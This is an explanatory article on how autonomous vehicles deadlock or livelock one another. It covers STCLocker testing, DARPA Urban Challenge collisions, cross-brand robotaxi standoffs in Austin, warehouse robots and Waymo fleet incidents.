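Most tests of driving software put one automated car among scripted traffic, so they can't show how cars running the same software interact. STCLocker, which Cheng and colleagues published in June 2025, simulates scenarios in which up to about six automated cars all run the driving system under test. Each car has a starting point, a destination and a departure time.

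The tool treats a car as stopped if its speed stays below a threshold, such as 1 cm per second, for five seconds. It then predicts the car's intended path just before it stopped, and the paths of the other cars. If the stopped car's intended path conflicts with another car's predicted path in both space and time, the tool draws an arrow from the stopped car to the other car. A closed loop of arrows counts as a deadlock.

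Deadlocks are rare among possible scenarios, so the tool searches for them. It favours scenarios in which many paths cross and the cars reach a crossing point slowly and at nearly the same time. It then adjusts the cars' start times. If one car reaches the point after 12 seconds and another after 8, the tool starts the first car two seconds earlier and the second two seconds later, so that both should arrive after 10. It can also change the routes.

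Cheng and colleagues tested two research systems. Roach is an end-to-end system, in which a single trained model turns a description of the scene directly into driving commands. OpenCDA is built from separate modules and lets cars communicate and cooperate. The researchers compared STCLocker with random scenarios and with DoppelTest, an older tool that looks for safety problems among several automated cars. The results are averages over five two-hour runs.

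Across both systems, STCLocker found 188.2 deadlock scenarios, against 58.8 for DoppelTest, the better of the two alternatives. When the researchers watched the recordings, they confirmed only about half of STCLocker's scenarios, but it still had more confirmed scenarios than DoppelTest, 94.6 against 34.2. The next table shows STCLocker's results for each system.

| Road layout | Roach: found | Roach: confirmed | OpenCDA: found | OpenCDA: confirmed |
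|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way intersection | 14.0 | 8.0 | 28.4 | 14.0 |
| T-junction | 24.2 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 10.6 |
| Roundabout | 11.6 | 7.0 | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| Highway merge | 15.6 | 10.4 | 50.6 | 19.6 |
| Total | 65.4 | 46.4 | 122.8 | 48.2 |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the low numbers for roundabouts to both systems handling roundabouts so badly that the cars had other problems, such as unsafe situations or losing their way. The low numbers are therefore not a sign of good cooperation.

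Switching off the adjustment of departure times reduced the number of deadlocks found for Roach from 65.4 to 37.4, a larger drop than switching off the changes to routes caused. This fits the symmetry argument, since two cars that arrive together have the least to distinguish them.

The researchers also replaced the wait-for graph with a simple timer that flagged any car standing still for too long. People confirmed 46% of the timer's finds as deadlocks for Roach and 20% for OpenCDA, compared with 68% and 40% with the graph. Most of the cars the timer flagged were not in a deadlock, even in a simulator full of driverless cars with crossing paths.

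### Why communication did not prevent it

Cheng and colleagues conclude from the counts of 65.4 deadlocks for Roach and 122.8 for OpenCDA that Roach, surprisingly, cooperates better than OpenCDA, the system designed for cooperation. The confirmed totals are almost equal, which weakens that conclusion. The two comparison methods, which don't aim for deadlocks, support it more. With random scenarios, people confirmed 5.4 deadlocks for Roach and 21.8 for OpenCDA, and with DoppelTest 5.0 and 29.2. OpenCDA seems to get into deadlocks more easily in scenarios that aren't designed to cause them. But the two systems differ in much more than communication, so the experiment can't show whether communication helped or hurt. Running OpenCDA with its messages switched on and off would be a better test.

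The experiment shows that cars can deadlock even when they are able to communicate. In one of the OpenCDA deadlocks, two cars were merging on a highway. The second slowed to join a line of vehicles behind the first, while the first slowed to keep clear of the second. Each reaction was reasonable, but together they stopped both cars. A message about what the other car intends is useful only if both cars also have a rule for choosing between their plans. Cheng and colleagues suggest that OpenCDA's fixed rules for cooperation don't generalise well and are sensitive to the order in which the cars decide.

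A negotiation can itself deadlock. *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* describes a scheme in which a car may cross only with permission from every car it has to ask, and each car can grant only one permission at a time. If two cars ask at the same moment, each may get permission from a different neighbour and then wait for the permission the other holds. The remedy is to time-stamp each request and make the car with the later stamp withdraw.

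Time stamps work as ranks only if the cars' clocks agree. Aoki and Rajkumar list failures of time synchronisation, control, communication and positioning among the faults that can cause deadlock even when the cooperation protocol works properly. They add that deadlock can also occur without a fault at a large junction or on a long single-track lane, where cars may be unable to detect or reach one another by radio until they are already stuck.

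### How much the simulations prove

STCLocker's results do not show how often deadlocks happen in real traffic. Roach and OpenCDA are research systems, not any robotaxi company's software, and the tool built its scenarios to produce conflict. The researchers also gave the cars perfect information about their surroundings, so that deadlocks would come from the cars' decisions and not from faulty sensors.

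The paper's timings give a rough estimate of how much STCLocker's search inflates the deadlock rate. If each road layout had its own two hours, STCLocker tried about 400 scenarios per system in a full set of runs. People confirmed deadlocks in about 12% of these for both Roach and OpenCDA, compared with about 1% for Roach and 4% for OpenCDA in about 500 random scenarios per system. Even the random scenarios placed several driverless cars together in a small area, which is still uncommon on most streets.

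Few testing tools are designed to find deadlocks. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight search-based testing methods with practitioners at a carmaker, and only one, STCLocker, was designed to produce them. Deadlocks between cars running the same system matter little while driverless cars are few, because those cars seldom meet. But the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the fleet's size, so doubling the fleet in one area creates about four times as many chances for two of its cars to meet.

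### Reserving the junction

*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposed that a computer at the junction decide when each car may enter. An approaching car asks to reserve the space it will need at specific times, and enters only if the computer approves. In simulations, this system had the potential to far outperform traffic lights and stop signs. Because a car reserves its whole path before it enters, four cars shouldn't end up each holding a quarter of the junction, but a badly designed reservation system can still deadlock. *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018) describes two cars in one lane, where the computer rejects the front car's request but approves that of the car behind, whose route is free. The rear car can't use its reservation because the front car is in the way,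 and the front car can't get one because its route now conflicts with the rear car's. The computer can avoid this by considering only the first car in each lane until that car has a reservation. *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* found that in light to moderate traffic, cars can get many of the same benefits without a computer at the junction by negotiating directly with each other. Both approaches require all the cars to follow the same protocol.

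## Vehicles built by different makers

Cars from competing companies run different software, and no common protocol determines which should give way. The best-documented case of such cars sharing a road is the Urban Challenge, a race held on 3 November 2007 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research arm of the US military. Eleven driverless vehicles, each from a different team, drove on the streets of a disused air base in Victorville, California. They had to cover about 60 miles under California's traffic laws, among cars driven by humans. A DARPA driver in a chase car followed each vehicle and could pause it by radio.

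Two of the vehicles, Talos from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Skynet from Cornell University, ran into each other at low speed. Members of both teams investigated the accident together, using both cars' logs. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) also lists the other collisions and close calls between driverless vehicles found in the logs and the race webcast. There were seven incidents in about six hours.

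| Time into the race | Vehicles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 h | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet blocked the oncoming lane at a jammed stop sign |
| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben began to merge into a lane where DARPA had just paused Knight Rider |
| 2 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path |
| 3 h | Caroline, Talos | Collision |
| 4 h | Odin, Talos | Both stopped, then both went |
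| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | Collision |
| 5 h 20 min | Ben, Talos | Both stopped, then both went |

Eleven vehicles driving for six hours total at most 66 vehicle-hours, so there was at least one incident for every nine and a half hours of driving. The true rate was probably higher, because DARPA removed several vehicles during the event and the list depends on which teams' logs the investigators had. Talos appears in five of the seven rows, which may reflect MIT's records as much as its car's driving. Talos still finished fourth, according to *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle* by Leonard, How and colleagues.

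### The jam at the four-way stop

An hour into the race, the University of Central Florida's Knight Rider stopped at a four-way stop and stayed there. Its chase car waited behind it, followed by a human-driven traffic car and then Skynet, fourth in line. DARPA's rules banned passing close to a junction, but Skynet was far enough back that the ban did not apply. After a wait, it pulled out to pass all three.

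Skynet was in the oncoming lane when another competitor, XAV-250, turned into the street towards it. DARPA paused both, let XAV-250 drive past, and then released Skynet. Skynet could not get back into its own lane and was too near the junction, so it pulled over to the kerb side and waited. Then Ben, a Toyota Prius, turned into the same street and stopped because Skynet was in the way. DARPA paused Skynet again, Skynet's chase car moved aside, and Ben got past. Ben did not need to mount the kerb, but the driver of its chase car did so to leave more room in case Skynet moved.

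The jam began as a simple queue behind one stalled car. Skynet's attempt to escape spread it to the second lane and may have brought it close to a true deadlock, since Ben needed the road where Skynet stood and Skynet needed a clear junction before it could leave. Once the junction was clear, Skynet drove off normally. A referee prevented a longer blockage because he or she could pause and release any team's vehicle in any order. City streets have nobody in that role unless a police officer arrives.

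Oren, who watched the same jam from the press area, described it differently in *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, writing that Skynet pulled out to pass and then "froze". To a bystander, a car that a referee has paused looks the same as one whose software has found no way forward, which matters for judging more recent incidents.

DARPA also dealt with blockages by removing the vehicles that caused them. It removed two early for driving too slowly and impeding traffic, and later Knight Rider and Caroline after too many blockages or bad manoeuvres. Oren thought that problems between the vehicles then dropped dramatically. The list gives less support for that, because four of its seven incidents happened at or after the three-hour mark. Removing the most hesitant vehicles may have prevented more jams than close calls.

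### Both stop, then both go

Two of the close calls began with one car yielding to another. In the first, Talos was waiting at a stop line to go straight and yielding to Odin, Virginia Tech's car, which was approaching to turn left into the same street. Odin stopped as it entered the junction. Talos then classified the way as clear and set off, but so did Odin. Odin accelerated much faster, so Talos braked, swerved hard to the left, and followed it down the street. DARPA did not have to intervene.

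Talos made the mistake because of how it measured danger. It used the time to contact,

t = d / v

where d is the distance to an approaching vehicle and v is the speed at which it is closing in. A car 20 m away at 5 m/s is four seconds off. As that car brakes, v falls and t can grow, and once it stops, t is infinite. In this calculation a car standing at the edge of the junction is no threat at all. But if it stands 5 m from the crossing point and accelerates at 2 m/s², it gets there in 2.2 seconds.

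The same thing happened between Talos and Ben an hour and twenty minutes later. Talos yielded, Ben stopped, t became infinite, and Talos began a left turn just before Ben also entered the junction. This time Ben was too far to one side to affect Talos's check of the path ahead, so Talos carried on and Ben stopped again.

Human drivers can make this mistake too, but they usually check what a stop means by looking at the other driver or waiting for a wave. The DARPA staff driving the Tauruses could not do this with the robots, and told the organisers afterwards that they had resorted to watching the front wheels for a sign of what the robots would do. Fletcher and colleagues point out that better sensors would not solve the problem, because even perfect detection of a vehicle shows only its current movement.

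*Multiagent Interactions in Urban Driving* (Beeson, O'Quin and colleagues, 2008) describes a more cautious car, which the University of Texas helped to build and which reached the semi-finals but not the race. It also divided distance by speed, and required a gap of ten seconds before it crossed. It waited if any route through the junction was unsafe, even one it didn't plan to take. This was a side effect of the software's design, but Beeson and colleagues thought it might be appropriate because the other vehicles could also be autonomous and so "perhaps unpredictable". This caution is sensible for one car, but if every team makes the same allowance for the others, more cars end up waiting for each other.

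### The MIT–Cornell collision

Four and a half hours into the race, Skynet reached a turn onto the main circuit with Talos some way behind it. Concrete barriers lined the turn, and Skynet's software had drawn the lane too narrowly. Small errors in its laser readings kept making the path look blocked, so the car repeatedly stopped and started. Then a nonexistent obstacle appeared on its internal map for about two seconds. Skynet braked hard, classified the lane as blocked, and reversed about a car's length to try again.

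Talos meanwhile drove round Skynet's chase car, stopped at the line, detected no traffic coming, and set off to pass Skynet on the left. Its software classed an object as moving only if it was going faster than 3 m/s, and treated everything else as a fixed obstacle. The MIT team had set the threshold that high because parked cars and walls could appear to move as Talos drove along and different parts of them came into view. Skynet was doing only about 1.5 m/s when it started forward again, so Talos treated it as a fixed obstacle and cut back in front of it to line up with the lane. If Skynet had been moving faster than the threshold, the software would have closed off the road ahead of it and made Talos yield.

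About half a second before contact, with roughly a metre to go, Talos detected that it had no safe path left. Skynet never reacted. Talos was outside the area that Skynet treated as its lane, and Skynet's side-facing lasers gave it poor information about a car alongside. Skynet began to track Talos as a moving object only one second before the crash.

The collision with Caroline, an hour and a half earlier, had the same cause on Talos's side. Caroline was standing still and then crept forward, while Talos kept replanning a route around what it treated as a fixed object. In both collisions on the list, a car moved too slowly for Talos to register it as moving. Cars also move this slowly when it is unclear who should go first. Software with such a threshold treats a car as stationary even when it is edging forward to signal that it is about to go.

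Only part of this was due to the cars' coming from different makers. Talos would also have failed to notice a second Talos creeping forward, so the threshold was a fault in its own design. The mismatch between the cars was in the assumptions built into their software. Talos's software had no category for a car that has stopped in a junction but is still trying to drive, and Skynet's disregarded a car that was overtaking outside its lane. Fletcher and colleagues call these "confounding assumptions", and note that both vehicles had handled many similarly complex situations without trouble. A team can find some of its own wrong assumptions by testing its car against copies of itself, but it cannot run the same test with a competitor's software.

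A Cornell team member told Oren after the crash that a bug in the throttle controller had stalled Skynet, but the joint investigation, which used both sets of logs, traced Skynet's stop-start driving to the narrow lane and the phantom obstacle.

### Timers for getting unstuck

All of these cars had rules for ending a long wait. A no-progress timer starts when a car stops making progress. When the timer runs out, the car relaxes one of its normal rules. Talos entered a passing mode after ten seconds behind a stationary vehicle, if DARPA's rules allowed it. Its software then treated the oncoming lane as drivable, checked it for traffic, and planned a path around the vehicle.

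When Skynet was blocked, it escalated its response over several minutes. It first confirmed that the blockage was not a brief sensor error, then reversed or looked for another route. If that failed, it cleared its record of nearby obstacles and started again. It then widened its lane, and finally ignored obstacles, starting with the smallest. It used some part of this procedure ten times in the race. To prevent livelock, in which the car would go back and forth forever, its designers did not let it reverse a second time at the highest level of escalation.

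These timers give a car liveness by suspending behaviour that other cars rely on, such as keeping to a lane or not driving backwards across a stop line. This is usually fine if the other cars carry on as normal, but it is dangerous if the other car in the standoff tries to escape at the same moment.

Skynet was carrying out its recovery procedure when Talos came past. Skynet had relaxed its lane limits, still found no way forward, and started a timer. Then a slight change in its laser readings made the path look clear just as Talos pulled out. A software bug had made the lane appear 3 m wider to Talos than it was, so Talos overtook without entering its passing mode. The effect was much the same as if two timers had run out together, because each car started around the hold-up on a plan that required the other to stay still.

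DARPA's guidelines told every team that if another vehicle failed to take its turn at a stop sign, their car should wait ten seconds and then proceed cautiously. On reaching a stop line, the Texas car spent about a second noting which other lines already had a vehicle waiting, and then let those vehicles go first. If two copies of it stopped at the same moment, each might wait for the other, and if both followed the ten-second rule, they might then start moving at the same time.

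1. Each notes the other as already waiting, and yields.
2. Neither moves, so both ten-second timers run out together.
3. Each checks for a ten-second gap in the traffic. The other car is standing still, so its time to contact is infinite and the gap looks fine.
4. Both set off.

Different timers would help, because if one of the cars waited only five seconds, it would be across before the other's timer ran out. The Texas car waited five seconds before passing a stationary vehicle, while Talos waited ten.

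Nobody coordinates the timers of competing companies, however, so whether they differ by enough is a matter of luck. Suppose that each car's timer runs out at a random moment between 5 and 15 seconds after a standoff begins, and that a car stays put once it has detected the other moving. If detection takes w seconds, the chance that both start before either has noticed is

1 − (1 − w/10)²

With a detection time of one second, the chance of both cars starting is 19%. With a threshold like Talos's, the other car does not count as moving until it reaches 3 m/s. At a gentle acceleration of 1 m/s², that takes three seconds and 4.5 m, and the chance of both starting rises to 51%. A difference in timers is therefore much less effective at preventing this if the cars are slow to detect each other's first move.

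### Robotaxis in Austin

On 3 November 2026, Chase Dowling, a passenger in a Tesla Cybercab in Austin, Texas, posted a photograph on X taken from inside the car. A Waymo had stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, whose screen still read "Arriving soon". Dowling wrote that the Waymo had "turned right at the light directly into the wrong lane", while a second Waymo came up behind the Cybercab. A photograph from the street shows the Cybercab boxed in between them. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) collects Dowling's posts.

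Dowling is the only known source for the cause. Alvarez quotes neither Waymo nor Tesla, and does not report how long the cars stood there or which moved first. Neither company has publicly confirmed that the Waymo turned into the wrong lane, or explained why it might have.

If Dowling is right, the standoff was partly one vehicle's error, and a human driver in the Cybercab's place would also have met a car in the wrong lane. The coordination problem began once the cars met. The Cybercab and the first Waymo each needed the road the other occupied, which made a two-car loop. The second Waymo was outside the loop but blocked the Cybercab's way back. The first Waymo might have been able to reverse, though that could have meant backing into a junction. Otherwise, the second Waymo had to back up before the Cybercab could.

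Waymo was better placed to clear the blockage, because its remote staff could in principle have dealt with both ends, while Tesla's could only have dealt with the car in the middle. It is not known whether either company's staff did anything.

A week earlier, videos had circulated of a Waymo, a Cybercab and a driverless vehicle from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, facing each other. They were on a narrow Austin street with cars parked on both sides, according to a short Chinese-language item, 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026). It cites the person who filmed as saying that the Waymo kept edging forward and would not give way while the Cybercab tried to back up for it, and that repeated movements back and forth did not clear the road. The item calls this a deadlock, but if that description is accurate, livelock is the better word, at least for the part where the cars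 kept moving.

It is also slightly puzzling that the standoff continued when one car was pushing forward and another was backing off, which should have ended it. Perhaps the Cybercab had no free space behind it, or the Zoox was in the way. 快科技 blames the companies' software for being unable to negotiate across brands. That may be right, but the video doesn't establish it, because human drivers would also have trouble on a street too full of parked cars to hold three vehicles.

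Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, a blog post about the same encounter, describes it as the first three-way showdown on film and mentions earlier "duels" between two robotaxis without giving details. Few other records exist, and some concern different problems. Shaikh (2026), in *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths*, describes a video of a near miss in Austin, which a Tesla influencer posted in February 2026. A driverless Tesla swerved to avoid an oncoming Waymo that appeared to cross the yellow lines as it turned onto the road. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has told a story about a large group of Tesla robotaxis blocking a road behind a Waymo that had hit a bus. Sherwood News compared the story with federal crash reports, which list three crashes between Waymos and buses in Austin. The Waymo was stationary in all three, so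 the details do not quite match Musk's story.

It is hard to tell from these accounts how often different companies' cars block each other. Operators have to report crashes to the federal government, but a standoff without contact produces no crash report and becomes public only if somebody films it. Several of the accounts also come from people riding in, promoting or running Teslas. But robotaxis from different companies must now meet constantly in Austin. If three fleets of equal size shared the same streets, two out of every three pairs of robotaxis would be from different companies. Most of those meetings presumably pass without incident, although the lack of reports is weak evidence of that.

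### When differences help and when they hurt

Cars from different makers are less likely than identical cars to have the symmetry that leads both to make the same choice, though their lack of shared rules may cause other problems. In the close call between Odin and Talos, Odin went first because it accelerated faster.

The go-or-yield game can put a number on this advantage. Suppose one car goes with probability m + δ in each round and the other with probability m − δ, so that m is their average boldness and δ measures how much they differ. Then

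- both go with probability (m + δ)(m − δ) = m² − δ²
- both yield with probability (1 − m)² − δ²

Suppose two cars independently decide whether to go, with probabilities p + δ and p − δ. Compared with two cars that each go with probability p, the chance that both go and the chance that neither goes each fall by δ², so the chance that exactly one goes rises by 2δ². Any difference in boldness therefore helps if the average stays the same.

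| Chance that each car goes | Exactly one goes | Both yield | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 68% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 32% | 4% | 64% |

A bold car and a cautious one take 1.2 rounds on average before either moves, compared with 2.8 for two cautious cars. The mixed pair is somewhat less safe, because the first movement is a clash in 19% of its meetings, compared with 11% for the cautious pair.

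The bold car also gets most of the benefit, because when exactly one car in the mixed pair goes, it is the bold one 94% of the time. Passengers of a company whose cars hold back could regularly have to wait for a competitor's cars, much as the early Google car waited for human drivers at the four-way stop. This gives each company a reason to make its cars bolder, and the last row of the table shows the result if they all do. There is a limit to this incentive, because the best reply to a car that nearly always goes is to yield. With the scores used earlier, going is the better choice only if the other car goes less than 20% of the time. But a company has to know how the other cars behave to choose the right reply, and competitors can change their software at any time. Waymo made its cars more assertive during 2025, so predictions based on their earlier driving would be out of date.

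The Urban Challenge offers a little evidence that assertive driving helps. Oren overheard someone on the Carnegie Mellon team say, in effect, "let them hit us for aggressiveness, just turn it up", apparently about the car's speed. Carnegie Mellon won and Stanford came second, and neither team's car is on the list of collisions and close calls. But these were also among the best-engineered vehicles in the race, so their success can't be attributed to assertiveness alone.

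Vehicles can also deadlock when their makers use different rules for who goes first. For example, one maker's cars might let the car nearer to a narrow gap go first, while another maker's let the car driving uphill go first. If the two rules are unrelated, the cars agree on who goes first in half of all meetings. In a quarter, both try to go, and in the remaining quarter, both yield. When both yield, waiting doesn't help because neither the distance nor the hill changes. If both makers used the same rule, whichever it was, nearly every meeting would have a clear winner. As an extreme example, vehicles with opposite conventions failed every time in the narrow-road simulations by Qi and colleagues.

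Differences in patience or boldness between cars are useful when the right-of-way rules leave a tie. Exact ties are rare, however, so situations that a common rule would settle should be much more common, and in those it is harmful for cars to follow different rules. This is a reason for makers to share a right-of-way rule and to vary, or randomise, what their cars do when the rule doesn't settle who goes first.

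Robotaxis can also have difficulty predicting each other. Herger argues that robotaxis trained to cope with erratic human drivers are now meeting other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. Suppose that human drivers who have stopped at a gap set off after two seconds on average, and that their chance of setting off at any moment does not depend on how long they have waited. A model trained on them would give a stopped car a 39% chance of starting within the next second. A car that uses this model and goes only when the chance is below 10% will wait. If the other car is a robotaxi that will not move until the road has been clear for some time, its real chance of starting is zero, but the prediction stays at 39%. Software can escape this by noticing that the other car has not moved for ten seconds, although its training data may contain few examples of what happens next, because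 people seldom sit facing each other for that long.

This account is plausible but unproven. The companies do not publish how their prediction models treat other robotaxis, and they can retrain the models as such encounters become common. The problem can also occur between cars from the same maker. In California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, the technology expert Ahmed Banafa blames rigid rules and the lack of eye contact for hesitation between driverless cars. He was discussing an incident that involved only Waymos.

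Radio messages between cars could do some of what eye contact does for people. Fletcher and colleagues suggested in 2008 that a car should make very conservative assumptions about other vehicles by default, and relax them for any vehicle that announces its intentions. This would work even when only some cars have the equipment, though a car would still have to decide how far to trust the messages it receives. According to 快科技, robotaxis from the three companies in Austin cannot communicate with each other.

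### Warehouses with several vendors

Warehouses can run into the same problem when they buy robots from several vendors, each with its own planner. Each planner may keep its own fleet free of deadlock and still allow a loop that includes robots from both fleets. If vendor A's robot enters a narrow aisle from one end and vendor B's from the other, neither planner detects the loop, because it includes a robot from the other fleet. Unlike a city, a warehouse operator can put a single traffic controller above all the fleets. VDA 5050, an interface standard from the German car and engineering industries, supports this by giving different makes of robot a common format for orders. The controller sends each robot a route and releases the route section by section, so one robot can be held at the aisle entrance until the other is out. The standard covers only the messages, so the controller still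 has to plan a sequence that lets every robot through.

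## Robotaxis of one fleet blocking each other

People have filmed Waymo robotaxis blocking each other on several occasions, although the cars run the same software and have the same operator, which might seem to make them as easy to coordinate as robots in a warehouse. The table applies the three questions from the first section to these incidents and some others that look similar. Many of the answers are judgements based on short videos.

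| Incident | A loop of waiting? | Would one move free the rest? | Would each have stopped alone? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honking depot, August 2024 | No | Nothing was stuck in the lot | No | Alarms setting off alarms |
| Parked van, November 2024 | Probably | Perhaps | Probably not | Possible deadlock |
| Dead-end street, December 2025 | Unclear | Yes, and it did | Perhaps, after the contact | Collision that blocked a street |
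| Narrow street, undated | Yes | Yes, if one reverses | No | Probably livelock |
| Atlanta cul-de-sac, May 2026 | Not among the 50 cars, perhaps among the eight | Perhaps, for the eight | Probably only at the sign | Many cars sent the same way |
| Miami Beach, summer 2026 | Apparently | Yes, and it did | Unknown | Brief standoff |
| Brannan Street, November 2026 | No | Yes, if the van or the first car moves | Only the first car | Plain queue |

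### Honking in the depot

In late July 2024, Waymo took over a parking lot beside apartment buildings in San Francisco, where its cars waited between rides. The Verge's *A nightly Waymo robotaxi parking lot honkfest is waking San Francisco neighbors* relies mainly on Sophia Tung, a software engineer who livestreamed the lot. Tung said the lot usually filled up at around 4 a.m. and that the honking could then go on for an hour.

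Waymo had recently programmed its cars to honk at any vehicle that backed up too close to them, to prevent minor bumps, according to the company's explanation in CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*. Waymo said the feature had worked well in the city, but the company had not expected it to go off so often in its own lots. Digital Trends reported that whenever a Waymo reversed into a space, the parked Waymos nearby would honk.

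If parked robotaxis honk at any car that reverses close to them, the number of honks grows faster than the number of cars. Suppose that cars fill a 50-space lot in random order and that each arriving car reverses close to four other spaces. If every car already in those four spaces honks once, n arrivals produce 2n(n − 1)/49 honks on average, which is about 24 honks for 25 cars and 100 for 50.

None of these cars was waiting for another, so this was not a deadlock. It still required more than one car, since a single Waymo in an empty lot would not have honked. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes chain reactions in the lot, but by Waymo's account the trigger was a car reversing, not another car's horn. One parking manoeuvre could set off several horns without one horn triggering another.

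A true chain reaction came later, after Waymo changed the software in mid-August. The Verge's *Waymo's robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake* describes the change as an apparent success inside the lot. But on the first night, several cars missed the entrance and drove into a cul-de-sac next door, where they queued up and honked. According to People, Waymo acknowledged that this was an unintended result of its fix and stopped its cars from using the cul-de-sac. A few days later, so many cars returned at once that a line formed on the road outside the lot. One car reversed towards those behind it, the next car honked and reversed too, and the reaction continued down the line.

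In the line, each car that reversed could make the one behind it reverse too. Suppose each reversing car makes r others reverse, on average. If r is below 1 and the line is long, a chain involves an average of 1/(1 − r) cars, or two for r = 0.5 and ten for r = 0.9. At r = 1, it runs to the end of the line. Backing away from a reversing car is a sensible way to avoid a bump, but in a close line of identical cars, each has the same reason to do it, so r is near 1. The cars were moving away from the lot they were trying to enter, which resembles livelock, but each responded only to the car in front, so a single chain had to stop at the last car.

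Engineers had updated the software at least twice by the time NewsNation published *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, then announced on Tung's livestream that all the cars had an update that solved the problem. According to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*, Nihalani added that Waymo had never intended the cars to honk at each other in the lot.

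SFist's *Waymos Infuriating SoMa Neighborhood With Cacophony of 4 am Horn Honking* (2024) guessed that each Waymo behaved as if it were honking at a human driver. That seems right, since a horn is a poor way to signal to a driverless car. The first fix apparently stopped the honking only inside the lot, because the cars still honked at other Waymos on the road outside.

### Face to face

Three of the incidents look more like real mutual waiting, but the evidence for each comes down to a single short video.

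California Insider describes a video posted on Instagram on 15 November 2024. Two Waymos were stuck behind an Amazon van on a San Francisco street. A third had stopped while apparently trying to pass the van from the opposite direction, with a fourth behind it. The published description does not include the outcome.

Normally a driver whose lane is blocked has to wait for oncoming traffic, so the third car should have gone first. There are at least two ways it could have got stuck:

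- **The first car had already pulled out to pass the van.** It and the oncoming car would then each occupy road that the other needed. One of them would have to reverse, but both had another Waymo behind them, so that car would have to reverse first.
- **The first car was still behind the van, and each car was yielding to the other.** Either could then have ended the standoff by going, without anyone reversing.

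The first would be a deadlock over occupied space, and the second over who goes first. Alternatively, the remaining gap may have been too narrow for the third car, which would then have stopped even on an otherwise empty street. In all three cases, the van's driver could have helped by coming back and driving off.

A second video shows two Waymos that met head-on in a San Francisco street with room for only one car. According to DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street*, they hesitated and repeatedly tried to edge past each other. This sounds like livelock, because the cars kept moving without getting anywhere. But DM News is a taxi trade blog, and its post is undated and includes no comment from Waymo. The post says the cars took far longer than human drivers would have, which suggests they eventually got past each other, but it doesn't explain how.

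The uploader described the clip as "10 minutes of amusement". If the standoff lasted that long and each attempt took ten seconds, the cars failed about 60 times in a row. Two cars with an even chance of breaking the tie on each attempt would fail that many times in a row about once in 10¹⁸ meetings. People tend to post the most extreme cases, but even if this was the worst of 10,000 similar meetings, the chance of success per attempt would have been only about 14%. The cars may have kept making matching moves, or one may have needed to reverse a long way and never tried.

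The third video, ABC News' *Waymos locked in standoff after self-driving cars struggle to turn at intersection* (2026), is 21 seconds long and comes from Miami Beach. It is dated 8 August, but it is unclear when the standoff took place. According to Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection*, two Waymos that were both trying to turn sat motionless near Fifth Street and Alton Road while traffic built up behind one of them. Then one turned right, and people cheered. Waymo did not immediately respond to the newspaper's questions.

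This standoff ended without anyone on the street stepping in, so it was not a deadlock in the strict sense. The car that turned may have done so because a timer ran out, it detected a safe gap or remote staff advised it. An onlooker could not have known which, or known during the first 20 seconds that the cars would get out of the standoff.

A single stuck car can cause a much longer delay. Miami New Times also reports that a passenger was trapped for 45 minutes on the ramp to a causeway after a Waymo reached the edge of its service area and stopped diagonally across the lane. Neither the highway patrol nor a Waymo technician would move it, and a tow truck eventually took it away.

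Three videos do not show how often standoffs happen, but a rough estimate is possible from the number of trips. By May 2026, Waymo was making more than 500,000 trips a week, or about 26 million a year. If people post two face-to-face standoffs a year, and a thousand go unposted for each of these, there would still be only about one standoff for every 13,000 trips. The figure of a thousand is a guess, and short standoffs like the one in Miami Beach could be far more common than this estimate.

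### The dead-end street

The three-car standoff of 6 December 2025 is the best documented of these incidents, although the video begins after two of the cars had touched. James Conrad, who wrote about it for a local website, said it happened at the corner of Kearny and Vallejo Streets in San Francisco's North Beach. One car was pointing uphill, and another was partway through a three-point turn. The third was coming downhill and, according to KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025), apparently stopped when it sensed the other two. It also blocked a man who had just driven out of his garage.

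Waymo told California Insider that two unoccupied cars had made minor contact at low speed "while making a multi-point turn on a congested dead end street". Its roadside assistance team then drove them back to the depot manually. Accounts differ slightly on the first step in clearing the cars. Conrad writes that a worker directed the turning car to back out, while InsideEVs' *'Causing "Waymo" Problems Than Necessary!'* describes what appeared to be a technician getting into a car and moving it, making enough room for another to start driving.

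The two cars may not have been deadlocked, even though moving one freed another. InsideEVs explains that a Waymo that detects an abnormal force goes into its minimal risk condition while remote specialists check its sensor data. If the contact triggered this response, each car would have stayed put whether or not the other was in its way. MotorBiscuit's *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood* offers this as one possible explanation and adds another, that one car would have had to reverse a few feet up a one-way road, which is technically illegal. Waymo has not said which explanation, if either, is correct.

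If the cars stopped because of the contact, they had failed to coordinate earlier, when both were using the same small space to turn round. In that case, the third car and the man from the garage were in an ordinary queue behind the accident.

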